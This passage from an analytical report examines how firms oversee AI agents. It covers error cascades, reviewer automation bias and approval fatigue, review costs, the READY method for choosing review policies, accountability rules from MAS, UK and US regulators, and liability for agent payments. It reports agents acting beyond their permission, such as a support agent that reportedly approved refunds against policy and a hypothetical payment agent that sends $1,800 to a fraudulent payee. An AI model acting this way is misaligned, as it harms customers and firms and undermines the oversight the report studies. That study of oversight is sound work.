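Real errors cluster, which is a sign that they aren't independent. *StateMirror* (2026) found that 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents contained hallucinated tool calls, which rest on a false assumption about the files or system the agent is working with. The affected runs averaged 5.3 such calls when the agent failed at its task and 3.1 when it succeeded, which works out to about two per run across the whole sample. If the calls had been spread randomly over runs of equal length, nearly nine in ten runs would have had at least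 one. Longer runs probably explain some of the clustering. For a given error rate, the simple formula therefore predicts too few clean runs and too few errors in the bad ones.

Errors also cluster because later steps inherit earlier errors. *Mozi* (2026), which proposes controls for drug-discovery agents, gives the example of an agent that picks a protein variant with no role in the disease. The agent may then spend hours of computing time searching for molecules that bind to it. Each later step can be correct given its input, so a checker who reviews them one at a time will approve them all. *Mozi* therefore puts quality checks between project stages to keep the next stage from building on a bad result. In a case from *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an agent made an unreliable prediction of a reaction's product and then looked up the product's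 properties. When the lookups behaved oddly, it repeated them without going back to the prediction.

Early checks may be especially valuable. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) found that in 68% of 116 faulty runs by research agents, the first error came at the first tool call. This result is partly an effect of the test, since the agents' first real action was typically a tool call.

The arithmetic also holds only if a checker who catches an error can repair the run. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Tracing the Cascade*. They gave an agent 346 questions about proteins and examined the 141 it got wrong. Other AI agents looked for false claims in its steps and replaced them with corrections from the scientific literature or the web. The original agent then continued from the corrected step, with everything before it unchanged. It reached the right answer in only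 65 of the 141 cases (46%), although the system could try several corrections. Among the 36 cases where the agent had relied on a false fact, it reached the right answer in 13.

These percentages describe whole runs, so they don't apply exactly to the 50-step example. As a rough guide, if checkers catch 80% of errors but only 46% of those catches lead to a repair, the chance of a clean run is about 73% instead of 90%.

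### What reviewers miss

The 80% figure is only an assumption about the people doing the checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review decades of automation research and argue that overseeing an AI system gradually makes people worse at overseeing it.

One reason reviewers miss an agent's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related cause is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with the AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. For example, a chemist who reads the agent's "yes" above a page about liver damage is more likely to answer yes. In most of the reviews at the banks and drug companies, people see the agent's draft first, because working from it saves time. A company could have reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's answer, but it would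 save almost no time on those cases.

Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. To find out, a company would have to know how many of the harmful requests users refused.

People also lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues see signs of this among programmers. They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became less familiar with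 the code they reviewed, which made even simple faults hard to fix. A senior engineer who had also stopped writing code would have the same problem when signing off on it.

If developers train models on people's approvals, a reviewer who approves bad work also risks training the next model to produce more like it.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and people's accounts of their own work, and they describe part of it as initial. The paper makes a strong case that review gets worse with repetition and disuse, but it doesn't provide a miss rate that a bank could apply to the people who check its payments.

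Better agents could make reviewers less alert, a concern O'Connell raises about drug factories in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 reports a day. If one in 20 is wrong, the reviewer sees two or three errors a day and has good reason to keep looking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, an error turns up about once a month. Even if the reviewer then caught only 10% of errors instead of 80%, about nine would get through per 10,000 reports, down from 100. The better agent is still worth having unless its remaining errors are much more serious than the ones it no longer makes.

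Some AI drafts are too long for people to check thoroughly. An opinion article, BioCentury's *the war of the claudes is coming*, points out that AI can draft a 90-page investigator's brochure, the document that tells doctors in a trial what is known about an experimental drug, in the time it takes to drink a coffee. Reading it at two minutes a page takes three hours, before checking any of the numbers. Yet drug companies depend most on human review for this kind of work. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, said drug companies are converging on a rule that nothing goes directly from a language model to a regulator. In the alliance's survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, far more than in any other area. Europe's draft Annex 22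 would also require trained staff to check a language model's output wherever the annex permits its use.

A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. If each independently misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4%, but they still miss 20% if the second signs because the first already has. A second AI model likewise doesn't help if it misses the same errors as the first.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions and show overseers what they need to know. They want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and let them keep practising the underlying work. A company can measure its reviewers by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they find. None of the banks or drug makers described here has published such a count.

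### The refunds that looked normal

IBM has reportedly encountered a customer-support agent that approved refunds against company policy. Reading the agent's messages is a poor way to catch this mistake, because a message confirming a refund looks the same whether or not the customer qualified. Complaints won't reveal it either, since few customers report a refund they weren't owed.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests for this kind of fault. An AI model audits a support agent's work, once with only the agent's goal and final answer, and once with every step the agent took. One fault it has to identify is a refund made without confirming that the customer was eligible. When given only the final answer, the auditor has no direct way to tell whether the agent skipped that step.

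A human reviewer also can't judge a refund without the purchase date, the policy and the record of what the agent looked up. It may be simpler to have the refund system check the deadline and refuse late claims. People would then review only the exceptions that require judgment, such as a parcel that arrived after the deadline.

### What checking costs

Human review can cost more than using the AI model. McKinsey, the consulting firm, found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for use of the AI model. Wei You Pan of MongoDB, the database company that supplies Novo Nordisk, cites these figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The figures cover one agent and exclude fixed costs, such as building it. Pan expects other work to give different results.

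Review's share of the cost depends partly on how cheap the model is, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that the bank reviews too much. If 72 cents of each dollar go to review and the other 28 cents fall by half, review's share rises to 84% even though the bank does no more reviewing. As AI gets cheaper, companies will therefore come under more pressure to cut review.

Suppose a company spends a dollar on each case, including 72 cents for review. If it instead reviews one case in five and sends out the rest unchecked, the average cost of review falls to 14.4 cents per case and the total cost to about 42 cents.

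Whether a company should review only a sample of cases depends on what an error costs. If 50 of every 1,000 cases are wrong and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, reviewing every case leaves ten errors, while reviewing a random fifth leaves 42. The smaller review saves $576 but lets through 32 more errors, so it saves money overall if the average error costs less than $18. A wrongly waived delivery fee might cost less than that, but a loan that the bank should have refused would cost more.

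A random sample is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If the agent misreads the same clause in ten cases, a one-in-five sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of them, and the company can then look for the others. The same sample has only a 20% chance of including a mistake that happens once.

Pan would rather choose cases for human review by risk. He suggests that a person should check a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but that an agent assembling documents within tight permissions may not need review. He accepts that some checks have to stay for accountability, even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. A company that follows this advice still needs to know which cases to send to a person and how many.

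### How READY chooses a review policy

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to answer that question in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They describe an agent that audits past hospital records, for example to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finds the time of the scan and the blood tests before and after it, checks whether the patient was already on dialysis, applies the medical definition, and gives a verdict with its evidence and level of confidence.

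The hospital first defines a successful audit, which can require sound evidence and correct procedure as well as the right verdict. It then runs the agent on representative cases with known answers and saves the results.

Next it lists the review policies it would consider, such as sending a clinician every verdict below a set confidence level. Because review happens after the agent finishes, the hospital can apply each policy to the saved results without running the agent again. If people stepped in partway through, their decisions would change what the agent did next, and the hospital would have to run or simulate each policy separately.

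For each policy π, the hospital estimates the reliability R(π), which is the share of cases that are right after any human review. It also estimates the average cost C(π), including the agent and the reviewers. It then sets a reliability target Y and picks the cheapest policy with R(π) ≥ Y. The table applies this method to an invented agent that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The agent costs 28 cents a case and each review costs 72 cents. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see and add none.

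| Cases that go to a reviewer | Number reviewed | Errors among them | Errors left | Reliability | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% | $0.28 |
| Confidence below 60% | 100 | 40 | 68 | 93.2% | $0.35 |
| Confidence below 80% | 300 | 75 | 40 | 96.0% | $0.50 |
| Confidence below 90% | 600 | 90 | 28 | 97.2% | $0.71 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 98.0% | $1.00 |

The cheapest policy that meets a 95% target is to review all cases below 80% confidence, which costs half as much as reviewing every case. For a 99% target, READY would report that no policy on the list can support the agent, because the reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

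In the last step, the hospital freezes the policy and tests it on new cases, because a policy that looked best on one set of cases may have done so by chance. The agent qualifies only if the new results show with statistical confidence that it meets the target. With 375 new cases, for example, it would need to score about 80% for the hospital to be 95% sure that its true reliability was above 76%.

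Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Working alone, the system using GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and the one using Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The two needed different amounts of human review, which a hospital comparing only these scores might have missed. To qualify at a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the Sonnet 5 system 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 audits.

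The amount of review is surprisingly high for such a small gain. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy to about 83%, above the 76% target. Either the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors, or the calculation allowed for a wide statistical margin or mistakes by clinicians. The target is also modest, since almost a quarter of the audits can still be wrong. That may be tolerable in a study of past care, but it would not be in choosing a patient's treatment.

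### Rare and severe errors

READY's basic target is an average, in which a wrong verdict that changes nothing counts the same as one that hides a death. Chatrath and colleagues therefore let a company also cap either the probability of a large loss or the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases. Capping that average, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk, would rule out a policy that is right 99.9% of the time but occasionally sends a large sum to the wrong account.

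Such a limit can only cover errors that appear in the test cases or that somebody thought to include. If 750 cases contain no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000. To be equally sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases with known answers and no severe errors.

Mistakes made with high confidence are particularly dangerous because they can skip human review. In the invented example, 25 of the 100 errors have a confidence of 80% or more, so nobody reviews them under the chosen policy. If one of them were catastrophic, even good reviewers would have no chance to catch it.

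The method also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, which fraudsters will try to prevent. Someone who discovers that a certain kind of forged invoice gets a confident approval will send more of them.

A company can require a person's approval for an action that could cause a severe loss, however confident the agent is. The 25 unseen errors would then go to a reviewer, who on the same assumptions would still miss five. If the agent has no permission to take the action, its confidence and the reviewer's attention matter much less.

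## Who is responsible for what an agent does

When a reviewer misses an agent's error, different people may be responsible for different consequences. Someone inside the company has to explain the mistake and correct its cause. A regulator may hold the company or one of its managers to account. If a customer or another firm has lost money, someone has to repay it. A company can therefore discipline an employee whom no regulator would pursue, and still have to cover the loss itself.

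### One wrong payment inside a company

In this invented example, an insurer uses an agent to pay claims. Two of the insurer's customers are called Maria Costa, and one of them writes to say that she has a new bank account. The agent puts the new account number on the other customer's record. A week later, it sends that customer's $38,000 fire damage payment to the wrong Maria Costa.

The insurer may have named an owner for the agent, such as the head of claims. BNY similarly gives each digital employee a human supervisor. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, suggests testing whether a bank can name one accountable person for each agent, rather than a committee or department. An owner knows in advance that keeping the agent's permissions narrow is their job, and could have blocked payments to recently changed accounts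 until someone had phoned the customer. Ownership becomes unclear when someone else controls the cause of an error. If the IT department switched in May to a newer model that matches names differently, and never told the head of claims, the head of claims is answering for the IT department's decision. An owner therefore needs the power to refuse such changes and to stop the agent.

The insurer could instead hold the employee who launched the agent responsible, much as Deutsche Bank does with developers who use coding assistants. But a developer can read the code before submitting it, while the clerk who started that morning's run of 900 claims couldn't read every file. This approach would also leave no one responsible when a run starts automatically.

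A third candidate is the reviewer who approved the payment. The approval screen showed the correct customer name, amount and claim number, but not the letter about the new account. The reviewer had 240 payments to approve in a six-hour shift, or 90 seconds for each. Finding the letter and comparing it with the customer's file would have taken about five minutes, and a similar check on all 240 payments would have taken about 20 hours.

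The audit log will nevertheless record that the reviewer approved the payment, which makes it easy for a manager in a hurry to blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact, the reviewer protects the reputation of the system and its designers by taking the blame. The Qualified Person who certifies batches of medicine is also personally responsible, but has access to the full production record and the legal power to refuse certification.

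Finally, a central committee may have approved the agent in March, after tests in which no two customers had the same name. A committee like BNY's review boards can spot weaknesses that a single department would miss. But the committee meets once a month and doesn't monitor the agent between meetings. If it made weekly checks of changed bank details a condition of approval but didn't record who should do them, probably nobody did the checks.

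Most large companies will need to divide responsibility for what an agent does. The owner could answer for the agent's permissions and design, including the approval screen, and the committee for the decision to launch. The reviewer could answer only for errors that a person could have noticed with the screen and the time provided. IMDA's guidance would let a company link an agent's identity to a department instead of a person, which is enough to trace a wrong payment but not to establish who in the department should have prevented it.

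### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced draft guidelines in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The draft made boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks and explicitly covered agents. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

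MAS expects each firm to have an inventory of its AI systems by the first date. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory should include each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. The insurer would therefore have to decide who is accountable before a payment went wrong. It wouldn't need a new committee, because MAS accepts existing ones that do the job.

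The firm also has to assess each use by how much harm poor performance could cause and how much autonomy the system has. For proofreading emails, a basic policy is enough, such as a ban on entering client information. MAS expects much stronger controls for credit decisions and insurance underwriting, and would presumably expect the same for an agent that pays claims. By the second date, firms should be able to test and monitor their systems and keep people in control of them. MAS's guidelines are not law, so a firm commits no offence by ignoring them, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses the firm's risk.

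MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for firms on agents. Its most detailed ideas so far are in a July 2026 white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with financial institutions and technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is a proposal and does not set out what supervisors expect now or will expect later.

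SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit, as Fintech News Singapore reports. Each action has to pass a series of checks before it takes effect. According to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, the first check is whether the agent is recognised and registered, and the next is which rules in the firm's "controls repository" apply to the action. A "disposition engine" then decides whether to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or observe it, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). The record is kept in a tamper-evident log, in which any later alteration would show.

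If the insurer had such a system, the software would confirm that the agent proposing the $38,000 payment was a registered claims agent. If the repository contained a rule about accounts changed in the past 30 days, the engine would escalate the payment and could show the reviewer the reason. Without that rule, the payment would go through as before, because the agent was allowed to pay claims and this was a real claim. Responsibility would then shift towards whoever maintains the repository. The record could also help the reviewer if the insurer logs what the approval screen displayed as well as which button the reviewer pressed.

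### Named managers in Britain

Britain has no separate regime for AI in finance, but its Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibilities within a firm to particular people. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out which parts of the business that manager answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

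A case that didn't involve AI suggests that when a supplier's agent fails, the manager in charge of the supplier may still be held responsible. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the project.

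One misdirected claim would be unlikely to lead to such a case. If the insurer's agent mixed up customers for months despite repeated reports, the regulator would look at the senior manager responsible for claims or technology well before it looked at the reviewer. The reviewer could still be held responsible, since most employees have to follow basic conduct rules, including one on acting with due skill and care. It is harder to say what counts as reasonable steps for an agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

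### What US supervisors ask

US supervisors have published several documents that mention agents, but none of them creates a new duty to name the person responsible for one.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, added agents as a topic to its December 2025 oversight report. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than supervisors ordinarily assume. FINRA also worries about agents that act without approval or beyond their authority, or that reason through so many steps that nobody can trace the result. For generative AI in general, the report describes logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version a firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*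 (2025). A record of model versions would help the insurer's head of claims show that the trouble began with IT's change in May.

FINRA's rules require firms to assign every registered broker to a supervisor. An AI agent isn't a registered person, so that rule doesn't give it a supervisor of its own, but a firm must still put a qualified person in charge of each line of business.

Banks have separate guidance on models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors won't criticize a bank for not complying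 with the guidance, even for the models it covers.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from October. Examiners are to judge a system mainly by what could happen if it failed. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, ranging from systems that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data to systems that have considerable autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The insurer's claims agent would fall in the highest tier if a bank ran it.

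Examiners can also look at who monitors an agent and who is accountable for it. For high-consequence uses, they may consider whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The insurer's reviewer had the authority to stop the payment but did not have the letter or the time to read it. By this standard, the approval step was defective, and blaming the reviewer would not fix it.

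The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that its language is mostly about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Law firms, which sell help with preparing for it, still urge banks to prepare, and they are probably right that examiners' questions matter even without a binding rule. In October, unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already asking banks what limits they put on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut them down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Banks will find these questions harder to answer if they haven't named an owner for each agent.

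### Air Canada and its chatbot

None of these supervisory rules determine who pays the customer. A small Canadian case from 2024 remains the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells people. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

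Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

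The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company that can't deny responsibility for its software's answers would find it even harder to deny responsibility for a payment its software made. The insurer still owes $38,000 to the Maria Costa whose house burned, because paying a stranger with the same name doesn't settle her claim. It has to pay again and then try to get the first payment back.

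### What supplier contracts leave with the company

The insurer might next seek compensation from the supplier that sold it the agent, but standard terms for AI services usually leave it little basis for a claim. They typically make the customer responsible for checking outputs and deciding where a person should review them. They also exclude indirect losses, such as lost business, and cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppliers are more willing to cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright.

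If the insurer pays $60,000 a year for the agent and it misdirects twenty claim payments of $38,000 each, the loss is $760,000. The insurer would bear $700,000 of that, less whatever it recovered from the recipients, even if the supplier had clearly broken the contract. The supplier would also argue that the contract promised software that reads letters and proposes changes, and that the insurer chose to let the agent make payments.

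Suppliers can reasonably argue that the customer should be responsible for what an agent does, because the customer sets its permissions and the supplier doesn't know whether the customer will use the model to write birthday cards or settle insurance claims. This argument is weaker when the supplier designed the whole insurance claims agent or changed the model without telling the customer.

A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms. The law firm Polsinelli recommends an AI addendum to supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. The addendum would define the permitted uses, give the bank audit rights and notice of important changes, oblige the supplier to cooperate with investigations, and address liability for errors or unauthorised actions that harm customers. Polsinelli warns that a supplier can introduce agents under a contract that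 predates them, so a bank may have accepted the risk without discussing it.

A contract may set out who pays when something goes wrong, but it doesn't transfer a firm's responsibility to its regulators. MAS holds financial institutions accountable for AI in their services even if another company developed or runs it. If a firm can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, MAS wants it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. US agencies are moving towards a lighter approach. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) describes new guidance on suppliers that they proposed in September. The guidance discusses indemnities and insurance but acknowledges that a bank may have to accept some remaining risk, and it would not be enforceable.

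Insurance may not cover that remaining risk either. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so high partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

### When a customer's own agent pays

Responsibility is least settled when the agent belongs to the customer, which is one reason several US banks have blocked such agents. Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a bank account and asks it to pay a $180 electricity bill, and the agent sends $1,800 to a fraudulent company with a name similar to the electricity supplier's. It is unclear who is responsible for the loss, because the customer authorised the agent to pay the bill but not to send that amount or to pay that company.

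In the United States, responsibility for an agent's payment depends partly on the payment method. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains the rules for credit cards and wire transfers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers most other electronic payments from personal accounts.

| How the agent pays | When the payment counts as the customer's | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
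| Credit card | The agent had authority or reasonably appeared to have it, which arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions | Often the merchant, because the customer can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
| Electronic transfer from a personal account | The customer authorised it, or gave the password to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop | Unsettled |
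| Wire transfer or business payment | The bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to | Usually the customer |

The middle row is unsettled partly because Congress passed the act in 1978 with human thieves and relatives in mind. Its rule about sharing a password refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. The bank can argue that software is neither, so the customer made the transfer with a faulty tool, like someone who mistypes the amount. The customer can reply that the AI company, which is an organisation, ran the agent and had no authority to send $1,800 to a stranger. The bank would answer that the customer gave that organisation the password. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

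Bank of America is keeping its limits on agents' access to accounts while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments authorised by AI, according to The Paypers. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that the bank is writing these rules with the agents' developers. The plan to have a person approve each payment comes from its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. For now, the bank tells customers not to share their passwords with AI tools and warns that they may be responsible for the consequences if they do, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

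Moynihan's approach would prevent some disputes, since a customer who sees "$1,800" on the screen will probably refuse. It would do less about the fraudulent company's name, which looks right at a glance. Like the insurer's reviewer, the customer would then have an approval on record for something the screen didn't show. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, similarly told Wired that consumers approve goals and not every click.

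Other banks have written terms that make the customer responsible. Wells Fargo's new terms do so even if an agent goes beyond its mandate. Customers who withdraw an agent's authority must keep proof and remain liable until they tell the bank, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the changes. The duty to tell the bank resembles the federal rule on shared passwords, but the demand for proof appears to be new. Wells Fargo's reason is that it can't see when customers withdraw authority in another company's app. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if an agent carries on even though the customer can prove it received the order to stop.

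Citi's terms cover even hacked agents. TechRadar reports that they exclude Citi's own AI tools, so customers take on no extra liability by using those. But a bank's terms can't take away the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. If a court decided that the $1,800 transfer was unauthorised under the act, the bank would have to refund it within the act's limits.

American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it, according to TechRound. Because the agents are registered, the company can identify which one made a purchase and refuse those that make too many mistakes, so it can estimate the cost of the promise. A bank that sees only a customer's password can't identify the agent, so it can't estimate its costs this way.

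MAS wants to give banks similar information through a "know your agent" protocol. A bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and how reliable it is, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in November (The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). If the agent was authorised to pay only $200 to the electricity company's account, the bank could refuse the $1,800 transfer. If the bank let the transfer through, it would be hard to argue that the customer should pay. But Chia left open who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions, and for now he advises customers not to share their passwords.

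## How agents change jobs: Salesforce, Klarna and national data

Companies remain responsible for what their agents do, so they still need people to check the work, but they may need fewer people to produce it. Salesforce, a US seller of customer-management software, and Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, have linked smaller staffs to agents that answer customers' questions. Most of the figures come from the companies or their chief executives, who had reasons to make the agents look good. Salesforce sells its agent platform, Agentforce, and Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public.

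### Salesforce's 4,000 support posts

In 2025 Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 by using Agentforce. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reports that he said the agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, and employees about as many in the same period.

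Benioff called this "rebalancing" headcount. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* reports that the company moved displaced staff into sales, consulting and customer success (helping clients get more out of the software). One department therefore lost 4,000 posts, but far fewer people may have lost their jobs.

On Salesforce's help website, the agent answers common questions alone. It passes a case to a person when the case needs judgment, is too complex or is extremely urgent, according to Fortune (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that Benioff compared this to a Tesla on autopilot that tells the driver to take over when it meets something it can't handle. As with Claude Code's requests for clarification, this works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. A fixed rule can cover some of the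 cases it would miss, for example by transferring every customer who reports that a whole system is down, but a rule for "needs judgment" is much harder to write.

Salesforce's agent handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year. Support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000, which is about one fewer case for every 18 conversations. The agent's effect may be larger than this, because Salesforce gained customers, who would probably have pushed the number of cases up without it. But many of the conversations must have replaced a search of the help pages or ended with a person anyway.

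An 8% fall in cases also can't explain a 44% cut in support staff. Agents may have shortened the cases that people still handle, or Salesforce may have had more support staff than it needed. It may also have wanted those people in sales. Benioff said that over the years the company had left more than 100 million sales leads unanswered because it lacked the staff, and that agents now get back to everyone who contacts it. The agents doing this work didn't replace employees, since no one had been following up those leads.

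### Klarna's 700 agents and its return to human support

In February 2024 Klarna said that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. But Klarna outsources customer service, as Fortune (2024) noted, so most of the people who used to do this work probably worked for other companies.

Separately, Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because, Finextra reports, the company didn't replace people who left. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, wanted to reduce it to 2,000. According to Fortune, by December 2024 he had stopped hiring and was promising employees a share of the productivity gains in their pay. This gave the people who stayed a reason to support the policy. The policy hurt applicants and the suppliers' employees, who had no say in it.

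In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring people so that customers could always talk to a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which the new workers logged in from home "in an Uber-type of setup". He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna still outsourced. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, Klarna's AI assistant had been doing roughly a fifth of the work.

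Siemiatkowski disputed the many headlines that treated the announcement as proof that the AI had failed, saying Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. The plan supports his claim, since the new staff were meant to replace outsourced workers, not the assistant. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had still changed its mind about human support, because a company that means to offer every customer a person can't keep shrinking that support indefinitely. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. GPA also writes that Klarna laid people off in 2024, which conflicts with the account of natural attrition.

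*Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, June 2026) describes a mixture of AI and human agents. Miller credits the AI assistant with about 1.3 million enquiries a month, equivalent to the work of around 800 full-time staff. The staff figure depends on how long a person would take to handle each enquiry. If each person works 160 hours a month, 1.3 million enquiries would require about 810 people at six minutes per enquiry, but only about 540 at four minutes.

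### Layoffs, transfers and posts left empty

A company can shrink a team in several ways, and they look very different in job statistics.

| What the company does | Who bears the cost | What job statistics show |
|---|---|---|
| Lays people off | The employees it dismisses | More people leaving jobs |
| Moves people to other work | Perhaps outsiders who wanted those posts | A change of occupation, if the data are detailed enough |
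| Leaves posts empty | People it would have hired | Fewer hires |
| Buys less outsourced work | A supplier's employees | A change at the supplier, possibly in another country |

Salesforce says it moved people to other jobs, while Klarna mostly left vacancies unfilled and bought less outside help. Goldman Sachs says it generally has new projects for developers who become more efficient. These changes would not appear as mass layoffs in national data, even if many companies made them.

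### From drafting to checking

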